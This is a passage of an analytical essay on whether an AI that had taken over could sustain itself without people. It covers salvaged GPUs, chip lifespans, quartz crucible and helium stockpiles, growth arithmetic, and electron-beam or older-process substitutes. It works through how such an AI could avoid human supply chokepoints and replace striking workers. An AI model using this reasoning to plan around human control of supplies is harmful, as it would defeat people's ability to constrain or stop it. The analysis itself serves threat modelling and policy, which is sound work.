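An independent supply chain would be enormous, so people would probably see it coming. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* argues that an infrastructure of ordinary robots and factories would have to grow to something like the size of the world economy, and that people would see it and attack it before it was finished. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* similarly argues that a competitive chip factory alone would be difficult to build in secret because of its size, special construction and heavy use of power and water.

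That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could build its own chip industry in hiding, at least with technology like today's, but it gives little reason to expect that people would stop one built in the open. Samsung and its rivals publicly announce their plans for unmanned fabs, and investors welcome them. People could watch every stage of an industrial explosion and see it only as companies making money. Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy, because whoever had one first would gain great economic and military advantages.

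To get a useful warning, people would have to measure how much AI still depends on them. Cotra would like someone to map everything that sustains AI, work out how many people it still needs, and track that number over time. The map would show whether those people work in fabs, power stations or quartz mines. Governments could decide in advance how low to let the number go, although the map wouldn't show what an AI intended. Cotra warns that the number may be unclear towards the end, when it is hard to tell whether the last few workers are essential or just cheaper than robots.

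### Whether people could withhold materials

People might also cut off supplies deliberately, to slow AI down before a takeover or to resist one. Around 2012, Gwern asked whether governments could slow computing by controlling chip factories, since fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Gwern had software copies of human brains in mind, but the reasoning applies to any AI that needs better chips. Berglas had already proposed a ban on making faster chips, modelled on controls on nuclear fuel. Making nuclear fuel is much harder than making a crude bomb from it, and making chips, which starts with ultra-pure silicon, is likewise harder than writing software. Berglas later stopped believing that hardware restrictions could work.

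Gwern took some hope from the history of nuclear weapons. He counted only eight nuclear states 67 years after Hiroshima, though many people had thought the weapons would inevitably spread to country after country. But when only the United States had the bomb, it declined to take extreme measures against the Soviet nuclear programme, even though that danger was much clearer than the danger from AI. Gwern concluded that governments would not use force against chip factories to delay AI. He also thought China probably wouldn't join any agreement to slow chip development, because its government's main task was economic growth and it distrusted international rules. This was a judgement about China in 2012, and Gwern expected some of those attitudes to change by 2040.

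The United States could cut off most of the world's supply of quartz crucibles without a treaty, but the shortage would affect every kind of chip. A crucible maker can't keep quartz out of AI chips while supplying it for the chips in cars and hospital equipment, and the chipmakers harmed would include American companies and those of close allies. The shortage also wouldn't hit AI first, because the AI chips already in use would keep running and AI companies could probably outbid most other buyers for new ones.

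Past accidents suggest how much a lost supply could raise prices. In 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan wiped out 60% of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packaging. Gwern quotes a dealer who saw memory prices on the open market rise from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. The explosion was only part of the cause, because a shortage was already developing and speculators made it worse. But prices soared even though the industry had found plenty of alternative resins within a week. In 2011, floods in Thailand struck the hub of a quarter of the world's hard-drive production, and the storage company Backblaze's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its earlier low. A deliberate quartz embargo would affect far more products, and it would affect AI only after everyone's stocks ran out.

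Recent proposals target the chips instead. Kokotajlo wants the United States and China to be able to verify a future agreement on AI by tracking where chips are and whether they are switched on. Inspectors would only need to find a large enough majority of the chips that any hidden data centre would be small by comparison. Methods for checking what the chips are computing need more research. Unlike a quartz embargo, chip tracking can focus on AI specifically. Withholding quartz would help mainly against a party making its own chips outside the agreement.

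During or after a takeover, the people who could withhold supplies would be the miners, refiners and engineers. A strike at a chokepoint could do real damage if the AI had no stockpile and no robots to replace the strikers. But the threat of strikes also gives employers a reason to automate. Samsung has built a system for sharing production data with its suppliers as groundwork for unmanned fabs, and the headline of TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) presents this as a way to stop union strikes from strangling the company. An AI would have the same reason to replace its miners before they had cause to strike. Withholding materials would therefore work best early and without warning, when the AI had done little to prepare, but people would be least willing to accept the resulting losses at that stage.

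## How far a small stockpile would go

The second premise of the argument from scarce materials is that an AI's stocks would not last if deliveries stopped. Those stocks would include finished chips and perhaps materials for making new ones. The finished chips determine how long the AI can keep running, and with enough materials it could replace those chips or add to them before it finds a new source.

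### Living on salvaged chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once. One AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI starts another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap and repair one another.

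Byrnes doubted that anything essential would break within weeks or months. Solar panels work for 30 years, and GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, reportedly last for decades. The AI wouldn't need good robots, since students have built $20,000 machines that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. Byrnes granted that the AI would need a long time to become able to run a chip industry, but thought it would have as much time as it needed.

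Another commenter objected that the power would fail first, because the grid would collapse within days and the AI would have no power for its chips within two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that the solar panel was in the story for that reason. Home solar systems where Byrnes lives shut down when the grid fails, but Byrnes said a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire, and so could the AI. The commenter had missed the solar panel, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

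The concession is right, but the grid still limits how large the AI can be at first. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 700 watts at full load. A 5-kilowatt rooftop array averages perhaps 750 watts over day and night, enough to run about one chip. Byrnes imagined the AI running on a single chip, but today's strongest models need several working together. Without the grid, the AI could survive at a much smaller scale, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would have no power until the AI had built or repaired a power plant.

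Another reader suspected that the process would never get going, because robots built from salvaged car parts would be less reliable and less precise than the robots that built them, and the work would wear out the original pair. Nobody settled this objection, which is stronger than the one about power because copying errors could accumulate however much electricity the AI had. But it applies mainly to an AI that starts with two crude robots, and an AI that had prepared could start with thousands of good ones.

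Gwern, whose essay on chip factories came up earlier, was replying to someone who doubted that even 10,000 robots could keep an AI running for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs. Gwern argued that the AI would have "an entire planet of GPUs" to use and would not be cut off from supplies. Gwern estimated that half of all semiconductors would still work after several decades, especially if unused. A century later there might still be billions of usable processors, some needing minor repairs. Those still wrapped in warehouses or on their way to customers would alone number in the millions.

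Most of those billions would be ordinary processors in phones, cars and home computers, which are much less useful for running a large AI. Byrnes guessed that big data centres would supply hundreds of millions of GPUs, which is too high for the chips that matter most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold by January 2026 at the equivalent of just over 15 million H100s. That is still far more than an AI would need if it can run on a handful.

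### How long chips last

AI Impacts put the lifetime of GPUs at five to seven years, far less than the decades that Byrnes and Gwern expect. Part of the disagreement is about what a lifetime means, because companies often retire chips that still work. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains, a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more by giving its electricity to newer chips that do more work per watt. An AI that couldn't get new chips wouldn't have that reason to discard old ones.

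Some of the shorter estimates of GPU lifespan have little evidence to support them. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the common claim that busy GPUs last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google engineer, apparently speaking in a paid interview. Goedecke contrasted this with Google's statement that some of its own AI chips were still fully used after eight years. According to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief said that GPUs shipped six years earlier were running at full utilisation. Both companies have an interest in sounding reassuring, and these examples don't show how many other chips of the same age had failed.

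Better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs sat in stacked cages, with cold air entering at the bottom. Goedecke reports that over 95% of the GPUs in the lowest cage still worked after three years. After six years, over 90% still worked in that cage's best-cooled positions and over 60% in its worst-cooled positions. The six-year figures correspond to losing about 2% and 8% of the chips a year.

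Newer chips run hotter, and large clusters of them fail often. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from GPU faults and 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory, which together equal about 9% of the chips per year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that went 56.6 hours between failures at best, or about 5% a year if every failure involved a different GPU. It also reports that H100s suffer memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s.

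However, a restart or a new cable is often enough to fix an interruption, without replacing the chip. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on an American research system and estimated that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra machines to cover for those out of service. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a worse figure from IBM, which had a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month and had to send many of the parts back to the vendor. That rate covers all hardware, so it could include failed power supplies and network cards. An AI without vendors would have to do these repairs itself or take parts from other machines.

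It could also slow the wear. One way chips age is electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wires until a gap opens. Engineers estimate the time to failure with Black's equation:

t = A · j⁻ⁿ · exp(E / kT)

Here j is the current density in the wire, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, and A, n and E are constants that depend on the metal and the design. With typical values (n = 2 and E = 0.7 electronvolts), cooling a chip from 80 to 50 °C makes the wires last about eight times as long. Halving the current as well multiplies that lifetime by four, though the chip then does less work.

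A whole GPU would not necessarily last 30 times as long, because fans, capacitors and solder joints fail for other reasons. Solder cracks when it repeatedly heats up and cools down, and a chip that ran on solar power only by day would go through one such cycle every 24 hours. The AI would do better to run fewer chips continuously from batteries and keep the rest switched off as spares.

By these measurements, between 2% and 9% of chips in steady use fail each year. At 2%, two thirds of the chips would still work after 20 years. At 9%, half would fail in a little over seven years, close to the AI Impacts figure, and 15% would still work after 20. Failures could become more frequent as the chips aged, but nobody has run modern AI chips long enough to find out. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's AI computing power even if chips never failed.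 An AI would therefore inherit mostly young chips.

At the pessimistic loss rate of 9% a year, an AI that started with the equivalent of 15 million H100s would still have about 2.3 million after 20 years, enough for over 280,000 eight-chip servers. A hardware lifetime of five to seven years would therefore not be a deadline for an AI that could keep even a small part of its original stock powered and repaired.

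### Chips as vitamin parts

Engineers who design self-replicating factories have studied a similar problem. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a 1980 NASA summer study, including plans for a factory on the Moon that would start as a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself from lunar soil. The team used "closure" to mean the extent to which such a system can supply its own needs. Full closure requires the right materials, enough energy and the ability to control the work. The factory must also be able to make enough of every part, fast enough.

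Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96% closure was achievable in some applications. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains the name by comparing the machines to people, who can reproduce but have to get vitamin C from food. If vitamin parts make up 4% of a machine's mass, each tonne of them is enough for 25 tonnes of machines.

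The NASA team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process per kilogram of product, using three lists of elements it might need. In every case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would provide over 90% of the required material. Getting all of it would take 45 kilograms for a design with 18 elements, but 2,984 for one with 84, because the factory would have to process huge amounts of soil to collect traces of the rare elements. The team concluded that it could be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%, or to design the factory around elements that were easy to get.

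Freitas and Merkle quote another researcher, Friedman, who put microelectronics at "the top of everyone's list" of vitamin parts (those a self-replicating system imports instead of making), because it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. An AI with a large stock of salvaged chips could use them in its mines, power plants and robots, and leave chipmaking until last. By the time it needed quartz, it might have had years to open a mine.

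A self-replicating factory that makes 96% of what it needs still stops copying itself when it runs out of the inputs it can't make. For a chip factory, these inputs include quartz crucibles and helium, so the number of chips a stockpile can support depends on how much of them each chip uses.

### How many crucibles a year of AI chips needs

One crucible can produce enough silicon for about 500 to 1,000 wafers, each of which is cut into many chips. The ingots for 300-millimetre wafers described at the start weigh about 270 kilograms. A wafer is about 0.78 millimetres thick, but with sawing and polishing each one uses up roughly a millimetre of ingot, or 165 grams of silicon. If 60% of the silicon ends up in good wafers, one ingot provides about 1,000. *Growth of 300 mm Silicon Single Crystals in a 24” Hot Zone*, by Tu, Dai and colleagues, describes commercial-grade crystals grown from only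 140 kilograms of silicon in a smaller furnace than most producers use. On the same assumptions, that amount would provide about 500 wafers, which serves as a low estimate.

A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, which is among the largest anyone makes. Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50 to 85% for the most advanced processes, so 30 to 51 of them would work. One crucible therefore supports between 15,000 and 51,000 large AI processors.

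Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used roughly 400,000 advanced logic wafers, about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million available for 2025 production. A later Epoch estimate, based on a different method, was nearly the same. At 500 to 1,000 wafers per crucible, 400 to 800 crucibles would be enough for a year's AI processors.

That leaves out the memory, which needs far more silicon than the processors. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that such memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, or 96 memory chips at 3 gigabytes each. If a wafer yields 300 good memory chips, the B300's memory uses about a third of a wafer, while its two large processor chips use about a twentieth.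 Some other AI chips have less memory for each processor. Across all AI chips, memory probably took two to three million wafers in 2025, and the silicon used to join memory and processors took perhaps half a million more.

| What the crucibles are for | Wafers a year | Crucibles a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors only | about 400,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Processors, memory and packaging | 3 to 4 million | 3,000 to 8,000 |

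These rough figures leave out test wafers and the many simpler chips in servers and robots. But a year's supply would be hard to store only if the figures were too low by a factor of ten or more. Even 8,000 crucibles, each about 70 centimetres across, would take up about 3,000 cubic metres and fit in one ordinary warehouse. Toquartz, a quartz supplier, says a furnace growing 300-millimetre crystals uses 8 to 18 crucibles a month. At the lower rate, 8,000 crucibles would supply about 80 furnaces for a year.

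AI chips also account for only a small part of the chip industry's polysilicon use. Each wafer takes about 270 grams of polysilicon, including waste, so four million wafers would take about 1,100 tonnes. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that all chips would take 33,500 tonnes in 2025, about 30 times as much. If the world's crystal growers held one month's supply of crucibles for all their customers, an AI that seized those crucibles could make AI chips at the 2025 rate for well over two years. It would have to give up every other use of new silicon, including chips for its robots, but it would have billions of salvaged processors for many of those jobs.

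The AI could also grow more crystals from each crucible by refilling it while it is still hot, as growers of solar silicon do but chipmakers' suppliers do not. According to The Quartz Corp's *The making of a solar wafer*, one crucible lasts about 400 hours and produces about eight ingots, each 250 millimetres across. A 300-millimetre crystal takes 60 to 100 hours, according to Toquartz, so 400 hours might be enough for four to six. Fraunhofer CSP, a German research centre, has equipment that grows several crystals from one crucible and can make crystals up to 300 millimetres wide.

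Growing several crystals from one crucible might not work for the best chips, because each crystal leaves impurities in the melt for the next one and the crucible wall slowly dissolves. The AI could use the first ingot from each crucible for its most demanding chips and the later ones for simpler circuits. Even if that only doubled the number of useful wafers per crucible, a stock of crucibles would last twice as long.

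### Which materials keep

Quartz is one of the easier materials to store. Quartz crucibles are made of a kind of glass and will last for decades if they stay clean and dry. Polysilicon will also last for decades in sealed bags. Finished wafers slowly change in storage. UniversityWafer's *Are Test Grade Silicon Wafers Good for My Research?* explains that old wafers grow an extra-thick layer of oxide, which shows up as haze. A fab can remove this layer with acid, though the wafer may need polishing again to be good enough for advanced chips.

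Gases differ mainly in how easily they escape. Neon reacts with almost nothing, and a good steel cylinder will hold it for years. Suppliers usually ship helium as a liquid, which slowly warms and boils, so the container has to vent gas after some weeks. Helium lasts much longer as a compressed gas in cylinders, and the United States kept a large reserve underground in a Texas gas field for decades. An AI that wanted helium for the long term would have to store it as a gas before its liquid supplies boiled away.

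Photoresist is much harder to stockpile. Most resists keep for a few months to about a year, even in a refrigerator, because their ingredients slowly react or settle out. Hydrogen peroxide, which fabs use for cleaning, gradually breaks down into water and oxygen. Hydrofluoric acid is more stable, but metal from its container can spoil it. An AI therefore couldn't rely on a ten-year stockpile of these liquids.

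But a chemical plant can make most of the liquids that spoil from common elements, so the AI would need the plant and the recipe, but not a rare deposit. Crucibles do require material from a rare deposit, but they don't spoil. Helium is harder to secure than most inputs because the AI could neither make it nor easily store it. If the AI still had to learn to make photoresist, it could run out within a year, even with a large stock of crucibles.

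### What growth does to a stock

How much faster growth uses up a stock is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI starts by using c crucibles a year and its use grows continuously at rate g. After t years it is using c·e^(gt) a year, and by time T it has used c(e^(gT) − 1)/g in total. Setting that total equal to the stock S gives the time until the stock runs out:

T = ln(1 + gS/c) / g

If use doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.693. A stock that would last 20 years at the initial rate of use (S/c = 20) then lasts ln(14.9)/0.693, or 3.9 years. Doubling the stock adds less than a year.

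| Stock, in years at the starting rate | No growth | Use grows 14% a year | Use doubles every year | Use grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 9.8 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 100 years | 20 years | 6.1 years | 4.9 years |

The faster rates are close to current growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from better chips, which don't need more quartz. But Epoch's wafer estimates imply that AI processors also used slightly more than twice as many advanced wafers in 2025 as in 2024. An AI that kept expanding at that pace would need very large stocks to gain even a few years.

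The AI's crucibles would make the same number of chips however fast it used them. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Enough crucibles for twenty years of production at that rate would add another 200 million, even if chip designs never improved. When the crucibles ran out after 3.9 years, the AI would have about 14 times the computing power it started with, minus any chips that had failed. It would need between 60,000 and 160,000 crucibles, far more than it could expect to find in existing stocks, so it would have to buy them in advance.

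The AI could also choose to grow more slowly. If a replacement source takes six years to open and fabs can run without people from the first day, the gap formula gives no gap for a 20-year stock at constant use, but a gap of about two years if use doubles every year. If use grew by 41% a year instead, the stock would last the six years and production would not have to stop.

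## Whether other materials or processes could do the job

An AI that runs short of a material has three ways to do without it. It can use another material in the same manufacturing step, change the step so it doesn't need the material, or build a different kind of device that skips the step. The third premise of the argument from scarce materials is true only if all three fail or take years. A substitute also has to avoid creating another shortage, since a new process may use more of something else that is scarce.

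Helium is the hardest material to replace by simply swapping in another. Gavin Harper, who studies critical materials at the University of Birmingham, told Axios that high-tech and medical users have no replacement for it, and called this a "fundamental physical constraint" (*Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*, 2026).

### Why helium is hard to replace

Fabs run helium behind each wafer to carry off the heat of etching, and the helium doesn't burn or react. It has the lowest boiling point of any gas, so it stays a gas in very cold equipment. This lets a purifier chill used helium until most of the impurities condense or freeze. Helium is also good for finding pinhole leaks in vacuum chambers, because it is rare in air and its atoms are tiny.

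| Gas | Heat conduction compared with helium | Boiling point | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 1 | −269 °C | Few sources |
| Hydrogen | about 1.2 | −253 °C | Burns, and reacts with many materials |
| Neon | about 1/3 | −246 °C | Rare and expensive |
| Nitrogen | about 1/6 | −196 °C | Conducts heat poorly, and can react in a plasma |
| Argon | about 1/9 | −186 °C | Conducts heat poorly |

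No other gas has all of helium's useful properties, but each use needs only some of them. Many processes already use nitrogen, argon or hydrogen to carry other gases. A fab could detect leaks with hydrogen diluted in enough nitrogen that it can't burn, though the test would be less sensitive. Helium is harder to replace for cooling wafers. If neon carries away a third as much heat, the fab has to run its etching machines at about a third of the power to keep wafers equally cool, so each wafer takes longer. The slowdown may be smaller in practice, because the gas behind a wafer is so thin that its atoms often fly straight from one surface to the other, which makes ordinary heat conduction matter less.

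"No substitute" therefore often means no substitute at a tolerable cost. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan says that neon could replace helium but might be 10,000 times more expensive.

Even that price might be tolerable for AI chips. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, or roughly 42 million cubic metres a year. Wafer makers shipped the equivalent of about 120 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2025, so the average wafer takes about 350 litres of helium. At $15 a cubic metre, that costs about $5. Using neon instead, at 10,000 times the price, would cost about $50,000 a wafer. That would put a company making chips for cars out of business, but a wafer that yields 30 to 51 working chips like the H100 brings in around a million dollars, at $25,000 or more for each finished product.

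The neon supply is a tighter limit. Chipmakers used about 600,000 cubic metres of neon in 2021, and replacing all their helium would take about 70 times as much. An AI that made only AI chips, at three to four million wafers a year, would need about twice the 2021 amount if its wafers used helium at the average rate. Advanced wafers go through more steps than most, so the figure could be several times higher, though recycling would reduce it.

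### The shortage of 2026

War in the Middle East then cut off a large part of the helium supply. Qatar had been producing about 30% of the world's helium, all at one gas complex, Ras Laffan. Fortune (2026) reported that the state gas company stopped production on March 2 after Iranian drone attacks and declared two days later that it could not supply its customers. Further strikes that month did damage that the company expected to take years to repair and to cut its yearly helium exports by 14%, or only about 4% of world supply. Most of the loss came from the shutdown and from Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. In November, Marketplace still put the loss at about 30% of world supply.

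The helium market had some slack beforehand. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the ratings agency Moody's showing that the world produced about 184 million cubic metres in 2025 and used about 170 million. Losing 30% of that production would leave about 129 million, 41 million short of demand. That gap is about as large as the whole chip industry's consumption.

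Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, looked especially vulnerable. It had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Russia and China then made the shortage worse by restricting helium exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April, and China imposed a temporary ban on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risks to ease quickly.

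Petroni and Orru reported that helium spot prices, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, more than doubled early in the war. By October they had tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). Regular customers also paid more. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, would raise its helium prices by an average of over 30% from July.

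American suppliers filled part of the gap. US helium exports rose 70% after the war began, according to census data in VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026). By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. St. John (2026) noted in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that the Geological Survey had put helium on a similar list in 2018 but later dropped it because the domestic supply seemed secure. The government also finished selling its helium storage system in 2024, and the system would have been useful two years later.

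### What happened to chip output

Chip production kept growing. Marketplace's evidence for this is thin, since it relies on a chemistry professor who hadn't heard of any plants shutting down and on a few companies' reassurances. Shipments of blank silicon wafers are a better guide, because a fab that can't run its machines has little reason to keep buying wafers. SEMI (2026), the chip equipment and materials industry's trade association, counted 3,573 million square inches shipped in the second quarter of 2026, 7.4% more than a year earlier. Third-quarter shipments reached 3,756 million square inches, 13.4% more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). Some buyers may have been stockpiling, but that probably wouldn't produce two quarters of growth if fabs were standing idle.

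Company reports are consistent with this. In May, ten weeks into the war, the industry analyst Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip sales or production in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (2026). TSMC's figures are especially useful because Taiwan had depended heavily on Qatar. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), managers reported that revenue had risen 12% in one quarter and that the company was using more of its capacity. Their prepared remarks didn't mention helium.

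Chen (2026) reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that worldwide chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, up 24.1% from the second. Chip prices were also rising, so the increase in sales is an imperfect measure of growth in production.

Output might have grown even faster with plenty of helium. But AI companies were buying nearly every advanced chip they could get, so chipmakers had good reason to run their machines at full capacity, and a serious shortage would probably have left some machines idle. The clearest cost was lower profit margins. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected the shortage to reduce its margin by about half a percentage point each quarter.

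Chipmakers managed this almost entirely without replacing helium. Hutcheson doesn't think it has any good substitutes, and the companies credited their suppliers, stocks and recycling rather than another gas. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's managers said the company bought helium from several regions and kept a safety stock. TrendForce cited a press report that this stock would last more than two months. Samsung and SK Hynix had enough to last until at least June. A Moody's analyst told Petroni and Orru that gas suppliers also had underground caverns, which together held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

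The same analyst thought the industry was resilient mainly because chip companies hardly care what helium costs, so they can outbid nearly everyone else. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* reports that this left drug makers and medical imaging short of helium in earlier shortages. Since 2026 began with more supply than demand, the shortfall of 41 million cubic metres had to come out of storage, extra production elsewhere, or helium that would have gone to users who couldn't pay.

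An AI cut off from people couldn't count on much of this, because it couldn't reroute orders to an American supplier or outbid a hospital. It could still draw on existing stocks and stretch them by recycling. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses on site. At 90%, a fab needs only a tenth as much new helium as it would without recycling, so the same stock lasts ten times as long. But Moody's warned that fabs have virtually no way to recycle the helium they use to look for leaks.

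The caverns could matter even more. Linde, the largest industrial gas supplier, opened one in Texas in 2025 that can hold over 85 million cubic metres. At the average of 350 litres a wafer, a full cavern could support AI chip production at its 2025 level for about 70 years. If AI wafers use five times the average, it would last about 14 years. An AI would have trouble building up such a store from nothing, but it might inherit one. The events of 2026 therefore provide considerable evidence that an AI could go a long time without needing a substitute for helium, though little evidence that a substitute exists.

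### Drawing patterns with electrons instead of EUV

Changing a process can remove the need for a material that has no substitute. Growing silicon crystals without a crucible would be one example. Byrnes, defending the idea that an AI with salvaged chips could rebuild an industry, suggested that it could replace EUV machines with many electron-beam machines. These would be far slower and would tie up much more equipment, so no company would choose them, but Byrnes thought, with some hesitation, that the technology was much simpler. Byrnes argued that today's supply chains are complicated because people design them for low cost at large scale, not for simplicity.

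An EUV machine projects a large piece of the pattern onto the wafer at once. Electron-beam lithography draws the pattern spot by spot, as a pen would. The time it takes to write one layer is roughly:

t = D · A · f / I

Here D is the electric charge the resist needs per unit area, A is the area of the wafer, f is the fraction of that area the beam must expose, and I is the beam current. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 10 nanoamperes, exposing half the wafer takes about 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days, for one layer. An EUV machine can expose 220 wafers an hour.

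At that dose, a square 10 nanometres on a side receives about 620 electrons. They arrive at random, so the number varies by about 4% from one square to the next. A tenth of the dose would take a tenth of the time, but the variation would rise to about 13% and the finest features would come out ragged. A stronger beam also helps only up to a point, because electrons repel each other and blur the spot.

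The practical way to go faster is to use many beams. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication sells a machine with about 262,000 beams, which chipmakers use to draw the master patterns for other lithography machines. Each pattern takes about ten hours. At the same speed per unit of area, a whole wafer would take about 50 hours. The Dutch company Mapper tried to build a faster machine for writing directly on wafers, with about 65,000 beams and a target of one wafer an hour, but the company went bankrupt in 2018.

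| Machine | Time per wafer layer | Machines needed to match one EUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 16 seconds | 1 |
| Many beams, at Mapper's target speed | 1 hour | 220 |
| Many beams, at the speed of the IMS machine | about 50 hours | about 11,000 |
| One 10-nanoampere beam | about 41 days | about 216,000 |

Both figures for many-beam machines are probably too optimistic for the most advanced chips, because master patterns are four times larger than the features they print and Mapper was aiming for chips with coarser features than today's best.

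At first, though, an AI wouldn't need to match the output of an EUV machine. If it started with the equivalent of 15 million H100s and lost 2 to 9% of them a year, it could replace the losses with about 6,000 to 45,000 wafers a year. At 20 EUV layers per wafer, those would need 120,000 to 900,000 exposures, fewer than one EUV machine can do in a year. If electron-beam machines worked 80% of the time, about 17 to 130 of them would be enough at Mapper's target speed, or 850 to 6,400 at the speed of the IMS machine. Making AI processors at the 2025 rate would take about 1,100 electron-beam machines at the faster speed or 57,000 at the slower one.

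Byrnes's suggestion is therefore plausible for an AI that is only trying to keep itself running, but much less attractive for one trying to double its number of chips every year. The machines also aren't very simple, because each one needs special chips to switch the beams on and off and has to handle a lot of data. A wafer has about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ spots of five by five nanometres, so writing one wafer an hour means controlling about 800 billion spots a second. Salvaged processors could provide the data, but the AI would have to build the switching chips or take them from existing machines.

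More importantly, electron beams wouldn't save any quartz or helium. The AI would still have to grow silicon crystals in quartz crucibles, cool wafers with helium while etching them, and supply resist, etching gases and acids. If it drew every layer with electrons, it would need no deep-ultraviolet lasers and so no neon. Electron beams are therefore a good reply to *The Silicon Leash*, which relies heavily on the difficulty of EUV, but pointing to them doesn't do much to answer the argument that an AI would run out of crucibles.

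### Older and simpler chips

An AI could also skip the finest patterns and make older kinds of chips. Companies trained many of the leading AI models of 2022 and 2023 on Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made entirely with deep-ultraviolet machines rather than EUV. On a common kind of AI arithmetic, the A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second on 400 watts, compared with 989 trillion on 700 watts for the H100. The A100 does more than half as much work per watt as the H100 and almost a third as much per chip. Part of the H100's advantage comes from better design, which a superintelligent AI could apply to older manufacturing processes too.

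Chips made with even older processes would need more power and silicon to do the same work. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, was made with a process about three generations older than the A100's. It could do 92 trillion simple 8-bit operations a second on about 75 watts, while an H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion. An AI would need about 22 of the Google chips to match one H100 on this measure, and they would use a little over twice as much power and about nine times as much silicon area. The old chip's full disadvantage is larger, because it could read its memory only about a hundredth as fast as an H100. Large language models constantly fetch numbers from memory, so most of the chip's arithmetic power would go unused unless the AI gave it faster memory.

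The newest processes bring smaller gains than these jumps. TSMC expects chips from its next generation, due in 2028, to run 10 to 15% faster than the previous generation at the same power, or to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. If each generation cut power use by 30%, a chip five generations behind would still use about six times as much power for the same work, though an AI with plenty of solar panels could accept that.

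Older chips can be made with simpler machines, but part of that advantage is lost because they need more wafers, and so more quartz, gas and acid, for the same amount of computing. If they took nine times the silicon area, matching the AI processors of 2025 would require 3,600 to 7,200 crucibles a year instead of 400 to 800, and a fixed stock would run out nine times as fast. Printing fine layers without EUV also takes repeated rounds of exposure and etching, which use more resist and gas, and the deep-ultraviolet lasers need neon.

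Truly old processes take fewer steps, and their larger features can tolerate dust particles that would ruin a modern chip. An AI short of machines or skill would have good reason to start with them. But if it were short of quartz or helium, it should use newer processes to get as much computing as possible out of every wafer.

### Computers that are not silicon chips

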